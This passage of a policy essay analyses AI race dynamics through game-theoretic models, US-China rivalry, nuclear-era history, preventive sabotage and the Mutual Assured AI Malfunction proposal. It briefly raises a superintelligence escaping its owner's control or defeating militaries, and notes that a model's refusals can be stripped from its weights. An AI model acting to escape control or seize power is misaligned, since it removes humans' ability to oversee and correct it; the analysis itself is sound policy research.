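In the right-hand column, teams that know every team's capability are safer than teams that know only their own. Halving enmity doubles the safety a leader chooses with a given lead, because a runner-up that knows it is behind gives up more readily. A team that doesn't know its rival's capability responds less, raising its safety only from half of its own capability to two-thirds.

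When teams know only their own capability, extra rivals can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. At low values of μ, extra teams still increase the risk.

### How much a small lead is worth

Armstrong and his co-authors assume that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their model of two states, a state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows the result approaches Armstrong's certainty:

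| Decisiveness *m* | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 62% |
| 6 | 65% | 95% |
| 20 | 88% | Over 99% |

For scale, a state that drops every precaution adds 1 to its score.

Revealing capabilities makes a race safer if the rivals turn out to be far apart, and more dangerous if they turn out to be close. In the model, if *m* is 6, enmity is 0.9, and two exactly level states know how their capabilities compare, each chooses a safety of 0.37, which means a 63% chance of disaster. If one state is instead more capable by 1, it takes every precaution. The other still takes risks and wins about 15% of the time, but the chance of disaster is only 10%.

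Whether openness helps on average depends on *m*. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, states that know both capabilities run less risk than states that know only their own when *m* is below 6, and more when it is above 6. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, so openness can do harm even when a small lead is far from decisive. This is because evenly matched rivals react strongly to *m*. A state in an even race that gives up 0.01 of safety raises its chance of winning by 1.5 percentage points at *m* = 6 and by 5 points at *m* = 20.

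What a state knows about itself may still matter more than what it knows about its rivals. With the same enmity and μ, and with the higher score always winning the race, Armstrong's formulas give a 20% risk if states know nothing about capabilities, 49% if they know only their own, and 49% if they also know their rivals'.

Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology is the next version of an existing one, and low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. A modest lead in chips could therefore settle the race if developers can reach superintelligence by enlarging today's models, but if they need a new idea, a laggard might find it first.

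The early history of the atomic bomb fits this account, though it is a weak test. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the Americans had begun to work faster and keep their findings secret. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which would explain much of the secrecy and haste without any change in *m*.

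These risks are higher if a loser's technology can also cause a disaster, as a careless company's AI could. If the safety of the outcome depends equally on both states' precautions, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own care, and the risk for teams that know nothing rises from 0% to 50% in the first table's middle column.

The leading American companies seem to be close to one another and to know it, which is alarming. Public benchmarks put them within a few months of each other, although their unreleased models leave some doubt. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging secrecy when enmity is high or capability matters a great deal, but they note that it can make trust harder to build. A developer could partly avoid this conflict by revealing its precautions but not its capabilities, which would also give its rivals the assurance they need in a stag hunt.

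### Racing against a rival who is not there

A developer can also be wrong about its rivals. In Armstrong's model, a leader at full enmity that is ahead by 1 but believes it is ahead by only 0.2 sets its safety at 0.2. It then runs an 80% risk of disaster to beat a rival that could not have caught it. The same happens if the rival is not racing at all but the leader believes it is.

The United States built the first atomic bomb partly out of fear that Germany would get one first. The fear was reasonable, since German scientists had discovered fission and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. By 1944 the American project was costing about 0.4% of national income. Edward Teller, one of its physicists, feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and urged the government to wait for more calculations. His colleagues showed that this was very unlikely, but some of them kept worrying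 until the first test, in July 1945. Germany had surrendered two months earlier without building even a working reactor. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb, later said that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail.

The Soviet Union encouraged the false American belief in a "missile gap" in the late 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said in October 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the United States would think itself too far behind to compete. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Instead of giving up, the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with its own 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Most of the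 American build-up therefore came after the government knew that the gap had never existed, so correcting a false belief does not necessarily stop the race it started.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States might have held back if the Soviet Union had proved that it was far ahead. But when the Soviet Union proved its ability in space by launching Sputnik in 1957, the United States sped up and launched its own satellite four months later. They say the reaction was different because the two countries were close in the space race. That may be right, but without an independent measure of the gap, their model could explain either reaction.

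Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was already under way in China. To keep up, he said, his company would need billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026).

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

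People who believe that the United States and China are racing usually argue that the winner would gain lasting dominance. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the commission's evidence threadbare. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the same year that China's leaders would come to see how much AGI mattered, and that the survival of free countries depended on beating China to it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both said democracies need to develop AGI before authoritarian states do. Ferguson also thinks the race is real, and that China has a reason to join it. He considers Beijing's insecurity rational because the United States will probably reach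 AGI first.

Critics have warned that talk of a race can be dangerous whether or not there is one. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered how the narrative could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. The defense analyst Paul Scharre argued in 2021 that military competition in AI was not an arms race, but that countries might skimp on testing if they believed it was one.

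The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-author Kristy Loke argued in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025) that the race to AGI was between American companies, which used the threat of a Chinese AGI to justify it. Ó hÉigeartaigh has also written that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

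Some of those promoters clearly stand to gain from the story. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz opposed a California bill that would have required safety tests, warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in requests for looser copyright rules and faster data-center construction. But a claim can be true even if companies benefit from it, so what China has published and done is better evidence.

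China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It mainly aims to spread AI through the economy. The country's five-year plan of March 2026 does mention AGI, but commits only to "explore development paths" for it. Even this may be overstated by the translation "AGI", because the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence". China's top economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

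Published plans cannot rule out a secret program like the Manhattan Project. But a state-led attempt to build AGI would need a great deal of computing power in one place, and Transformer reports no concerted government effort to centralize it. Rendall and colleagues add that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are missing so far. The Chinese government also supports releasing open-weight models, which would be a strange policy for a country seeking a decisive advantage, since its rivals can download them.

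Spending is harder to interpret. Transformer notes that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, had raised roughly $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Those figures compare companies, not countries, but the United States has also received far more AI computing power than China. China's smaller share may not reflect smaller ambitions, because American export controls limit the chips it can buy.

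There is also evidence on the other side. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites reports that the state-owned Bank of China announced a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in investment, and that officials advised Chinese AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States. The money may not be for AGI, and the travel advice may be meant to protect trade secrets, but neither suggests that the government sees AI as an ordinary industry.

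The American government also isn't behaving as one would expect in a race to superintelligence. It has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China, with conditions. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the administration's AI chief, said that winning meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Both governments seem to be competing mainly over who uses AI most widely and whose AI others use, while companies in both countries pursue AGI.

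China's aims matter less to the American companies than the argument implies. The best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, whatever Beijing intends, and a country can reach a dangerous capability without aiming for it. The aims matter more for what the two governments could agree on. They have much less to fight over if each would be content with a strong AI industry than if each wants to be first to superintelligence.

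Talk of a race could also help cause one, as Rendall and colleagues warn. In the stag hunt described earlier, caution was the better choice only if a player was more than two-thirds confident that the other would be cautious too. A Chinese official who is 80% sure of American restraint has reason to support restraint at home. If speeches about American dominance lower that confidence to 60%, the official has reason to race, even though neither country's aims have changed.

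### How calls to slow down sound abroad

A suspicious rival can read even a safety proposal as evidence of hostile intent. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, which called for a way to slow or pause frontier development. The pause would be collective and verified, and would need both the United States and China to take part. Two weeks later, five researchers responded skeptically in Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). They noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares three days before the call, and that a pause could protect its lead over newer companies. They pointed to its work for American intelligence agencies, and warned that a pause based only on agreement among companies could become "a rhetorical tool in state competition".

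A Chinese reader might understandably call the proposal containment, a policy of holding China back, though the Fudan researchers do not. Three weeks before its call for a pause, Anthropic had urged American policymakers "to lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China, partly through tighter limits on chips. If both countries then stopped training new models, China would remain behind. A shared ceiling on capability would be easier to accept, because the country that was behind could still reach it.

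Some Americans are just as suspicious of calls for caution that involve China. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for cooperation on AI rules, the head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, said that Chinese propaganda was trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centers. He accused lawmakers like Sanders of "walking right into it".

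This suspicion weakens the people in each country who want more caution. In July 2025, days before a major AI conference opened in Shanghai, the Trump administration published its AI plan, which began by saying that the United States was in a race "to achieve global dominance". Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

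## When rivals hold back without an agreement

Rivals can hold back without trusting each other if each has its own reasons to do so. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that the United States and the Soviet Union shared an interest in avoiding nuclear war that "does not depend on trust and good faith". His example was nuclear testing, which both countries had stopped without signing an agreement. Each was giving up better weapons, but each expected the other to abstain only as long as it did so itself. The halt lasted from late 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

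Schelling (1980) recalled a scholar of nuclear strategy who knew that enemies could have common interests, but had thought these could be separated from the conflict. In an AI race the two are hard to separate, because moving faster to win customers from a rival also raises the risk to both developers.

If nobody writes a limit down, each side must be able to recognize it from the other's behavior. Schelling therefore thought that a halt to all nuclear tests would last longer than a halt to certain kinds, and that enemies in a limited war were much more likely to avoid nuclear weapons altogether than to keep to some agreed number. Fearon (1998) points out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that there are always many possible deals, and states must settle on one before they can enforce it. A simple, obvious limit also saves some of this bargaining, even if it favors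 one side.

AI has no line as obvious as a nuclear explosion. A company can see when a rival releases a model, but it is much harder to tell whether the rival is developing models faster than anyone can make them safe.

### Two firms and a moving safety line

In September 2026, while the heads of several American AI companies were calling for slower progress, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government help. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other, whereas in the static race models each team chooses its precautions once.

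Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Its capability grows at that speed, so a firm that races for a year gains one unit. A safety line, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the line. Above it, disaster strikes at a hazard rate (the chance per year, given that none has happened yet) that may grow with the distance from the line. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. After a pause begins, the danger continues until the safety line catches up with the models that already exist.

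When a firm moves at full speed, its progress raises its own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. Suppose α is 0.5 a year, β is 0.3 a year and *g* is 0.5, and the firms discount future profits by 30% a year. Each firm's profit then grows by 20% a year if both race, and by 10% if both move at the speed of safety.

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy tells a firm what to do in any position:

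- If it is behind, it races until it catches up.
- If it is ahead, it may push on a little, but then it waits for safety or its rival to catch up.
- If the firms are level, both race up to the safety line and then move along it at speed *g*. If they are slightly above the line, both pause until safety reaches them.

The leader gives up its lead because it expects the follower to slow down too once they are level. The follower hurries to catch up because waiting becomes less attractive to the leader the longer it takes.

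If the firms are too far above the line, they race forever, because a pause would give up too much growth and leave them in danger for too long. In the example, where the hazard is 15% a year anywhere above the line, this happens once they are about half a unit above it. Racing covers that distance in half a year, and safety would need a year to make it up. Firms that care only about profit will therefore pace themselves only if they start early.

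### When pacing pays and when racing persists

The condition for pacing to pay is easiest to see when the hazard is the same at every distance above the line. Racing raises the growth of each firm's profit from 10% to 20%, a gain of (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 10 points. It also brings the hazard, and a 10% yearly risk of losing everything reduces the value of future profits exactly as much as 10 points less growth. So pacing pays both firms at least as well as racing when

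hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β),

which is 10% a year here. If the hazard grows with distance, the same condition applies to the "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the safety line equally valuable.

Racing can remain an equilibrium well above 10%, however. In an equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing its strategy alone, and slowing down alone is expensive. When both firms slow down, each loses 25 points of growth from its own slower progress but gets back 15 because its rival's progress does less damage. A leader that slows down alone loses the full (1 − *g*)α, or 25 points, so it does this only if the hazard is above 25%. The two cutoffs create three regions. The values below are multiples of a firm's current yearly profit, starting with both firms on the safety line:

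| Hazard above the line | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 5 | Racing only |
| 15% | 4 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 30% | 2.5 | 5 | Pacing only |

Below 10%, no threat or promise can sustain permanent pacing, because a firm that races alone does at least as well as if both raced. Between 10% and 25%, the firms are in something like a stag hunt, so each will pace only if it expects the other to. One way to sustain pacing is for each firm to pace as long as the other does and to race forever after any breach. Above 25%, the threat to race forever is no longer believable, because a firm in the lead would rather slow down than carry it out.

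Public remarks by two chief executives fit the middle region. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). A company gives up nothing by saying this, so the remarks are weak evidence of what either would do.

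The model's hazard is "low" only from the firms' point of view. At 5% a year, two racing firms have a 39% chance of causing a disaster within ten years, but they still earn more on average than they would by pacing, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took some account of the harm to society.

Cooperation between the firms can also be bad for the public. At a hazard of 15%, the example meets the paper's conditions for an arrangement that earns both firms more than pacing does. The firms take turns, one racing while the other waits, and both race forever if either breaks the pattern. Profit during a firm's turn grows by 50% a year, which more than offsets the 30% discount and the 15% risk. But the first turn alone takes the frontier above the safety line.

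Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that the size of a shared disaster does not affect whether rivals race. In his model, the first to deploy AGI wins nearly everything if it is safe, and both sides suffer the same disaster if it is not. The expected loss from disaster is the same whether a player goes first or second, so it cancels out, and the decision depends only on the prize and the cost of deploying.

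The cancellation depends on the rival deploying with the same risk if the player holds back. A firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model faces the same problem if it is level with a rival that will race whatever happens, because slowing down leaves the danger unchanged. The papers therefore differ mainly over whether the rival would respond to restraint. Tan assumes the rival will accelerate regardless, which may be realistic in the last days of a winner-takes-all race. That assumption fits today's competition less well, because companies earn money from the models they already have and can change course many times.

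### What faster safety research can do

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that wait for it give up less growth. With a constant hazard, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers one cutoff from 10% to 2% and the other from 25% to 5%. If safety research advanced almost as fast as a racing firm, even a small constant hazard would rule out racing.

Faster safety progress does less to discourage racing if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the line, because it also keeps racing firms closer to the line and so makes racing less dangerous. Suppose each unit of capability above the line adds a fixed number of percentage points to the yearly hazard. In the example, with *g* at 0.5, racing stops being an equilibrium when a unit adds more than about 25 points. As *g* approaches 1, that cutoff falls only to 5 points. If a unit adds 4 points, racing remains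 an equilibrium as long as safety advances more slowly than a racing firm.

In that last case, pacing is also an equilibrium once *g* is high enough, and both firms would prefer it to racing. But more safety research cannot move them from racing to pacing unless each has a reason to expect the other to pace.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

So far each firm has seen the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival doesn't know about it. A firm that secretly starts racing gains (1 − *g*) units on its rival for each year of the lag. Once the rival finds out, it races too, but it can't close the gap because both are at full speed. With a one-year lag in the example, the firm that raced first ends up half a unit ahead and, until disaster strikes, earns about 16% more than in an even race.

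Whether that is worth starting a race depends on the hazard. In the example, pacing survives only if the lag is no longer than this:

| Hazard above the line | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 11% | 4 months |
| 12% | 8 months |
| 15% | 22 months |
| 20% | 4.6 years |
| 25% or more | Any length |

A lag of ten months, which is how long OpenAI kept o1 secret, would undo pacing at a hazard of 12% but not at 15%. The model may be too optimistic about lags, because it assumes that a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. Companies use unreleased systems in their own research, so a secret lead could grow faster than the model assumes.

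A firm can therefore benefit from letting others see its internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using outside evaluators who work inside the companies, such as staff from METR. Schelling made a similar argument about missiles. Suppose each country feels safe as long as its enemy has less than twice as many missiles. If both know the numbers, they can stop at a modest level, but if neither knows, each may feel it has to keep building. In the static race models, by contrast, teams could not use knowledge of a rival's capability to reward restraint or respond to a breach, and having that knowledge sometimes made them less careful.

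Seeing what a rival does may not be enough to make a firm hold back if it doubts that the rival would ever stop. *Racing to Ruin* studies this in a model where stopping is permanent and each firm may be facing a rival that will race whatever happens. News that a firm has stopped reaches the other after a random delay. Quicker news reduces what a firm loses by stopping first, since a reasonable rival will soon notice and follow. But it also reduces what a firm loses by racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops.

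The second effect can win for a while. In the paper's main numerical example, with its rates read as yearly, suppose each firm thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is reasonable:

- If news takes two years on average, the firms can both stop at once, although racing forever is also an equilibrium.
- If it takes 15 months, waiting for proof has become too tempting, and they can only race.
- If it takes less than ten months, stopping first pays.

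Such a small amount of trust is enough here because the hazard in the example is so high, about a 63% chance of disaster in the first year. At lower hazards, the firms would need to trust each other more. When trust is low, a small improvement in transparency could make matters worse, even if a large one would help.

### A third developer, and disagreement about the danger

The pacing model has only two firms. Suppose they are moving along the safety line at half speed when a third firm, a quarter of a unit behind, starts racing. It gains half a unit a year, so it catches up in six months and then pushes the frontier past the line. From then on, the other two can't reduce the danger by slowing down, and they lose profit if they try. A quarter of a unit is three months of racing, roughly the gap between the best closed and open-weight models.

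A third developer does less damage if it also prefers to stop when the others do. Fudenberg and Koh argue that the result in *Racing to Ruin* for firms that see each other perfectly extends to any number of firms. Each firm that stops knows the others will see it stop, and the last one left also prefers to stop. Developers may also keep holding back when another is far behind them. France tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union still held off testing for another year and a half.

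More developers also mean more chances for a mistake. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) includes imperfect intelligence, misinterpretation and poor control over one's own side among the uncertainties that make an arms race harder to calm. Suppose each firm has a 5% chance per year of appearing to cheat when it has not, and any apparent breach sets off a permanent race. Restraint then has a 60% chance of lasting five years between two firms, but only a 28% chance among five. Restraint would survive more of these mistakes if firms responded more forgivingly, like the leader that waits for its rival to catch up.

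Disagreement about the hazard may be harder to overcome. Both firms in the model know the hazard, but in reality nobody does. Suppose firm A thinks it is 15% a year and firm B thinks it is 5%. B expects to earn more by racing, so it races. A would have been willing to pace, but 15% is below the 25% at which slowing down alone makes sense, so A races too. If A thought the hazard was 30%, it would slow down while it was ahead, but B would soon overtake it and set the risk for both. The more optimistic developer decides for everyone, as with the mistaken release of a dangerous model.

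In another version of Tan's model, each developer thinks its own AI is less likely than its rival's to cause a disaster, though they can't both be right. The harm from a disaster then no longer cancels out, and it becomes a reason to hurry. Suppose a company thinks its AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance. If a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, winning the race seems to prevent 100 units on average. If a disaster would do ten times as much harm, the apparent benefit of winning is also ten times as large. Two companies that both reason this way will therefore race harder the more they fear a disaster.

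Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model also leaves out theft and copying. If rivals can quickly copy a secret advance, a cheater's lead is worth less, so there is less reason to cheat. But the model treats a system at the safety line as harmless whoever has it, when a thief who removes the safeguards may make it dangerous, even if both firms have kept to the pace of safety.

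## Stability between rival states and the threat of sabotage

In the models above, a developer that falls behind can speed up, slow down or give up. A state can also attack the leader's project before it succeeds. Fear of such an attack might make the leader hold back, but an actual attack could start a war.

### The security dilemma and strategic stability

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of the security dilemma, in which a state that arms to protect itself makes other states less safe, whatever it intends. They arm in response, and the first state may end up in more danger than before. Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attacking was easier than defending and when nobody could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The second condition applies to AI, since a model that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people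 who exploit them.

In her own chapter of the collection she wrote with colleagues, Kreps adds that outsiders can count missiles but cannot easily see progress in code, data and private computing clusters. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when each state has to guess how far the other has got. She concludes that faster development could be safer, provided rivals can observe it. But a fast race gives states more reason to hide their progress, so speed might only bring the danger forward.

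Rivals have strategic stability when neither can gain by striking first or by building faster. Nuclear missiles on submarines help with both. An enemy cannot find and destroy them all at once, so a surprise attack would bring retaliation. A few dozen surviving warheads could also do so much damage that building thousands more adds little. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to try to remove the "incentives for a first nuclear strike" by giving priority to weapons that would survive one. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this the only formal agreement on strategic stability to date.

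A technology that seems likely to give its first owner lasting dominance threatens both kinds of stability. It gives each state a reason to build faster, and it gives a state that expects to lose the race a reason to attack while it can still stop its rival.

### When attacking looks safer than waiting

A state makes a preventive attack to weaken a rival before an expected threat grows. The target could be a data center, a chip factory, the power supply, the AI model or the people who build it. A simple calculation shows when such an attack might look worthwhile.

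Suppose the state that is behind counts being dominated by its rival as a loss of 100, and a nuclear war as equally bad. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage, and a 40% chance that the leader would then use it to dominate others. The danger from waiting is therefore 20%, and the expected loss is 20. The state has two ways to attack:

- A cyberattack has a 50% chance of stopping the project and a 2% chance of leading to nuclear war.
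- A missile strike has a 75% chance of stopping the project and a 20% chance of leading to nuclear war.

If an attack fails but does not start a war, the state faces the same danger as before. With a danger of *D* percent, the expected loss is 2 + 0.98 × 0.5 × *D* for the cyberattack and 20 + 0.8 × 0.25 × *D* for the missile strike:

| Danger from waiting | Loss from waiting | Loss from a cyberattack | Loss from a missile strike |
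|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | **2** | 3 | 20 |
| 20% | 20 | **12** | 24 |
| 80% | 80 | 41 | **36** |

The cyberattack is better than waiting once the danger exceeds about 4%. The missile strike is better than waiting above 25%, though the cyberattack is better than the strike until about 62%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a state that wants only to survive could decide to attack a rival that has not threatened it.

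War would hurt both sides, so the leading state should be able to offer a deal that both prefer, such as a promise to leave the other state alone. But it would have the most reason to break that promise after winning the race, when nobody could punish it. The political scientist James Fearon identified this commitment problem in 1995 as one of the reasons rational states go to war.

Some American statements make such a promise even harder to believe. Katzke and Futerman quote an essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and hopes for an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a replacement that lacks this rule. Such a safeguard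 would be hard to trust, since anyone who holds a model's weights can usually remove its refusals cheaply.

States do not always attack when this logic implies they should. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 but never attacked the Soviet bomb program. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that China might be content to follow the United States closely and put American discoveries to better use. China would then have little reason to destroy research it hoped to learn from.

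Fearon argues in the same collection that even very advanced AI would probably not free a state from the fear of nuclear retaliation. To disarm an enemy, the state would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at nearly the same time. The operation would have thousands of steps, and nobody could rehearse it. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because the enemy could smuggle bombs across the border. North Korea's nuclear weapons already protect it from invasion by far richer and more populous countries.

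If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state has much less to fear from waiting. But nuclear weapons would not deter an AI that had escaped its owner's control, and Fearon takes no position on that risk. A state might also attack a rival because it wrongly believes the rival is about to neutralize its nuclear weapons. Mueller therefore advises the leading state not to oversell what AGI could do for its military, though he notes that AI companies have a strong incentive to do so when seeking investors.

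### The Manhattan Trap

People who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that other states know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would then be extremely dangerous.

War is the most immediate danger. If American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear forces, China would have reason to attack before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways a race could avoid a serious risk of war, and think each undermines the case for racing:

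- China might not realize what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing to build it, and the United States would lose its main reason to race.
- The United States might hide its progress. But the data centers, the electricity they use and the movements of researchers would probably give the project away.
- China might think it had a good chance of winning. But then the race would be so close that neither country could spare time for safety.

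If better security stops China from keeping up by stealing American research, China has more reason to attack. Strict security may also require putting the whole American project in a few places, which makes it easier to bomb. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. The game is weak evidence of how real leaders would act, because they would be risking their own cities.

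The winner might also lose control of its superintelligence. A system that can defeat the world's strongest militaries could defeat its owner's military too. A decisive advantage implies very rapid progress, since rivals would otherwise have time to catch up. Such rapid progress leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the system.

Even if the winner kept control of its superintelligence, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. An American project meant to protect democracy from China could therefore end democracy in the United States.

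Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman think the countries are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. By the same calculation as in the earlier stag hunt, a country does better by holding back if it is more than about 11% sure that its rival will too. They therefore think an agreement could work even if verification were far from perfect.

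The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each country would need to be 50% confident in the other. If it were worth 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of confidence would help. Katzke and Futerman justify the low value by assuming that states care most about survival. As Delaney notes, a government more interested in dominance might accept a higher risk of war.

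The probabilities matter just as much. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If building also carried a separate 15% risk of a catastrophic war, the total risk would be about 24%, and the United States would do better to wait. With a 5% risk of war, the total would be 14.5%, and it would build. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but their conclusion depends on it.

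They also assume that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI. That seems doubtful today, because the companies that sell the leading commercial models are the ones trying to build superintelligence. Their argument also applies only to people who expect a decisive military advantage. A company racing for customers, or a government that wants a strong AI industry, has other reasons to keep going.

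### How mutual sabotage would work

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of attack to stop anyone from racing to superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They call this proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. They think that something like MAIM already exists, because states can sabotage each other's AI projects, and that governments should make it more stable.

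MAIM has four steps:

1. **Watching:** Each state spies on its rivals' most advanced AI projects.
2. **The trigger:** A state acts if a rival seems about to begin an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. Today's research, in which AI assists people, does not count.
3. **The ladder:** The state starts with covert sabotage, such as quietly spoiling a training run. If that fails, it can move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers or their power supply.
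4. **Deterrence:** A state that expects its rivals to wreck a project has less reason to begin it.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose this trigger because a recursion could turn a short lead into a very long one. Suppose a recursion makes research ten times as fast and one country starts three months before another. By the time the second country starts, the first will have made two and a half years' worth of progress at the old speed. A recursion also involves little human oversight, so even the leading country's allies might fear that it would lose control.

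Several other measures are meant to keep sabotage from turning into war. States would tell one another in advance how they might respond to dangerous projects, and build data centers away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would avoid heavily fortifying their data centers, because rivals could take that as preparation for a race. Later, states could let one another inspect their data centers, and so rely less on spies.

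### Can rivals see the trigger?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a rival's progress is harder to observe than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the same doubt about whether a state could recognize the critical threshold in time. Satellite images of a new data center don't reveal whether its chips are being used to serve customers or design the next model.

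Nuclear weapons were easier to inspect than AI is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, though a treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. AI has no equivalent measurement that experts on both sides would accept.

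Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 suspicious projects are real recursions, and spies correctly identify 90% of those but wrongly flag 5% of the rest. They would raise 45 correct alarms and about 48 false ones. A state that attacked after every alarm would be wrong slightly more than half the time.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence more dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that spies already watch rivals' technology, and that MAIM would encourage states to share more information. This is a good reply if states would attack anyway, and Hendrycks and Khoja think attacks are unavoidable without cooperation. But the United States held back from attacking the Soviet bomb program, so attacks may be less certain than they suppose. If states would otherwise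 wait, a policy of acting on alarms could cause attacks.

### Where is the red line?

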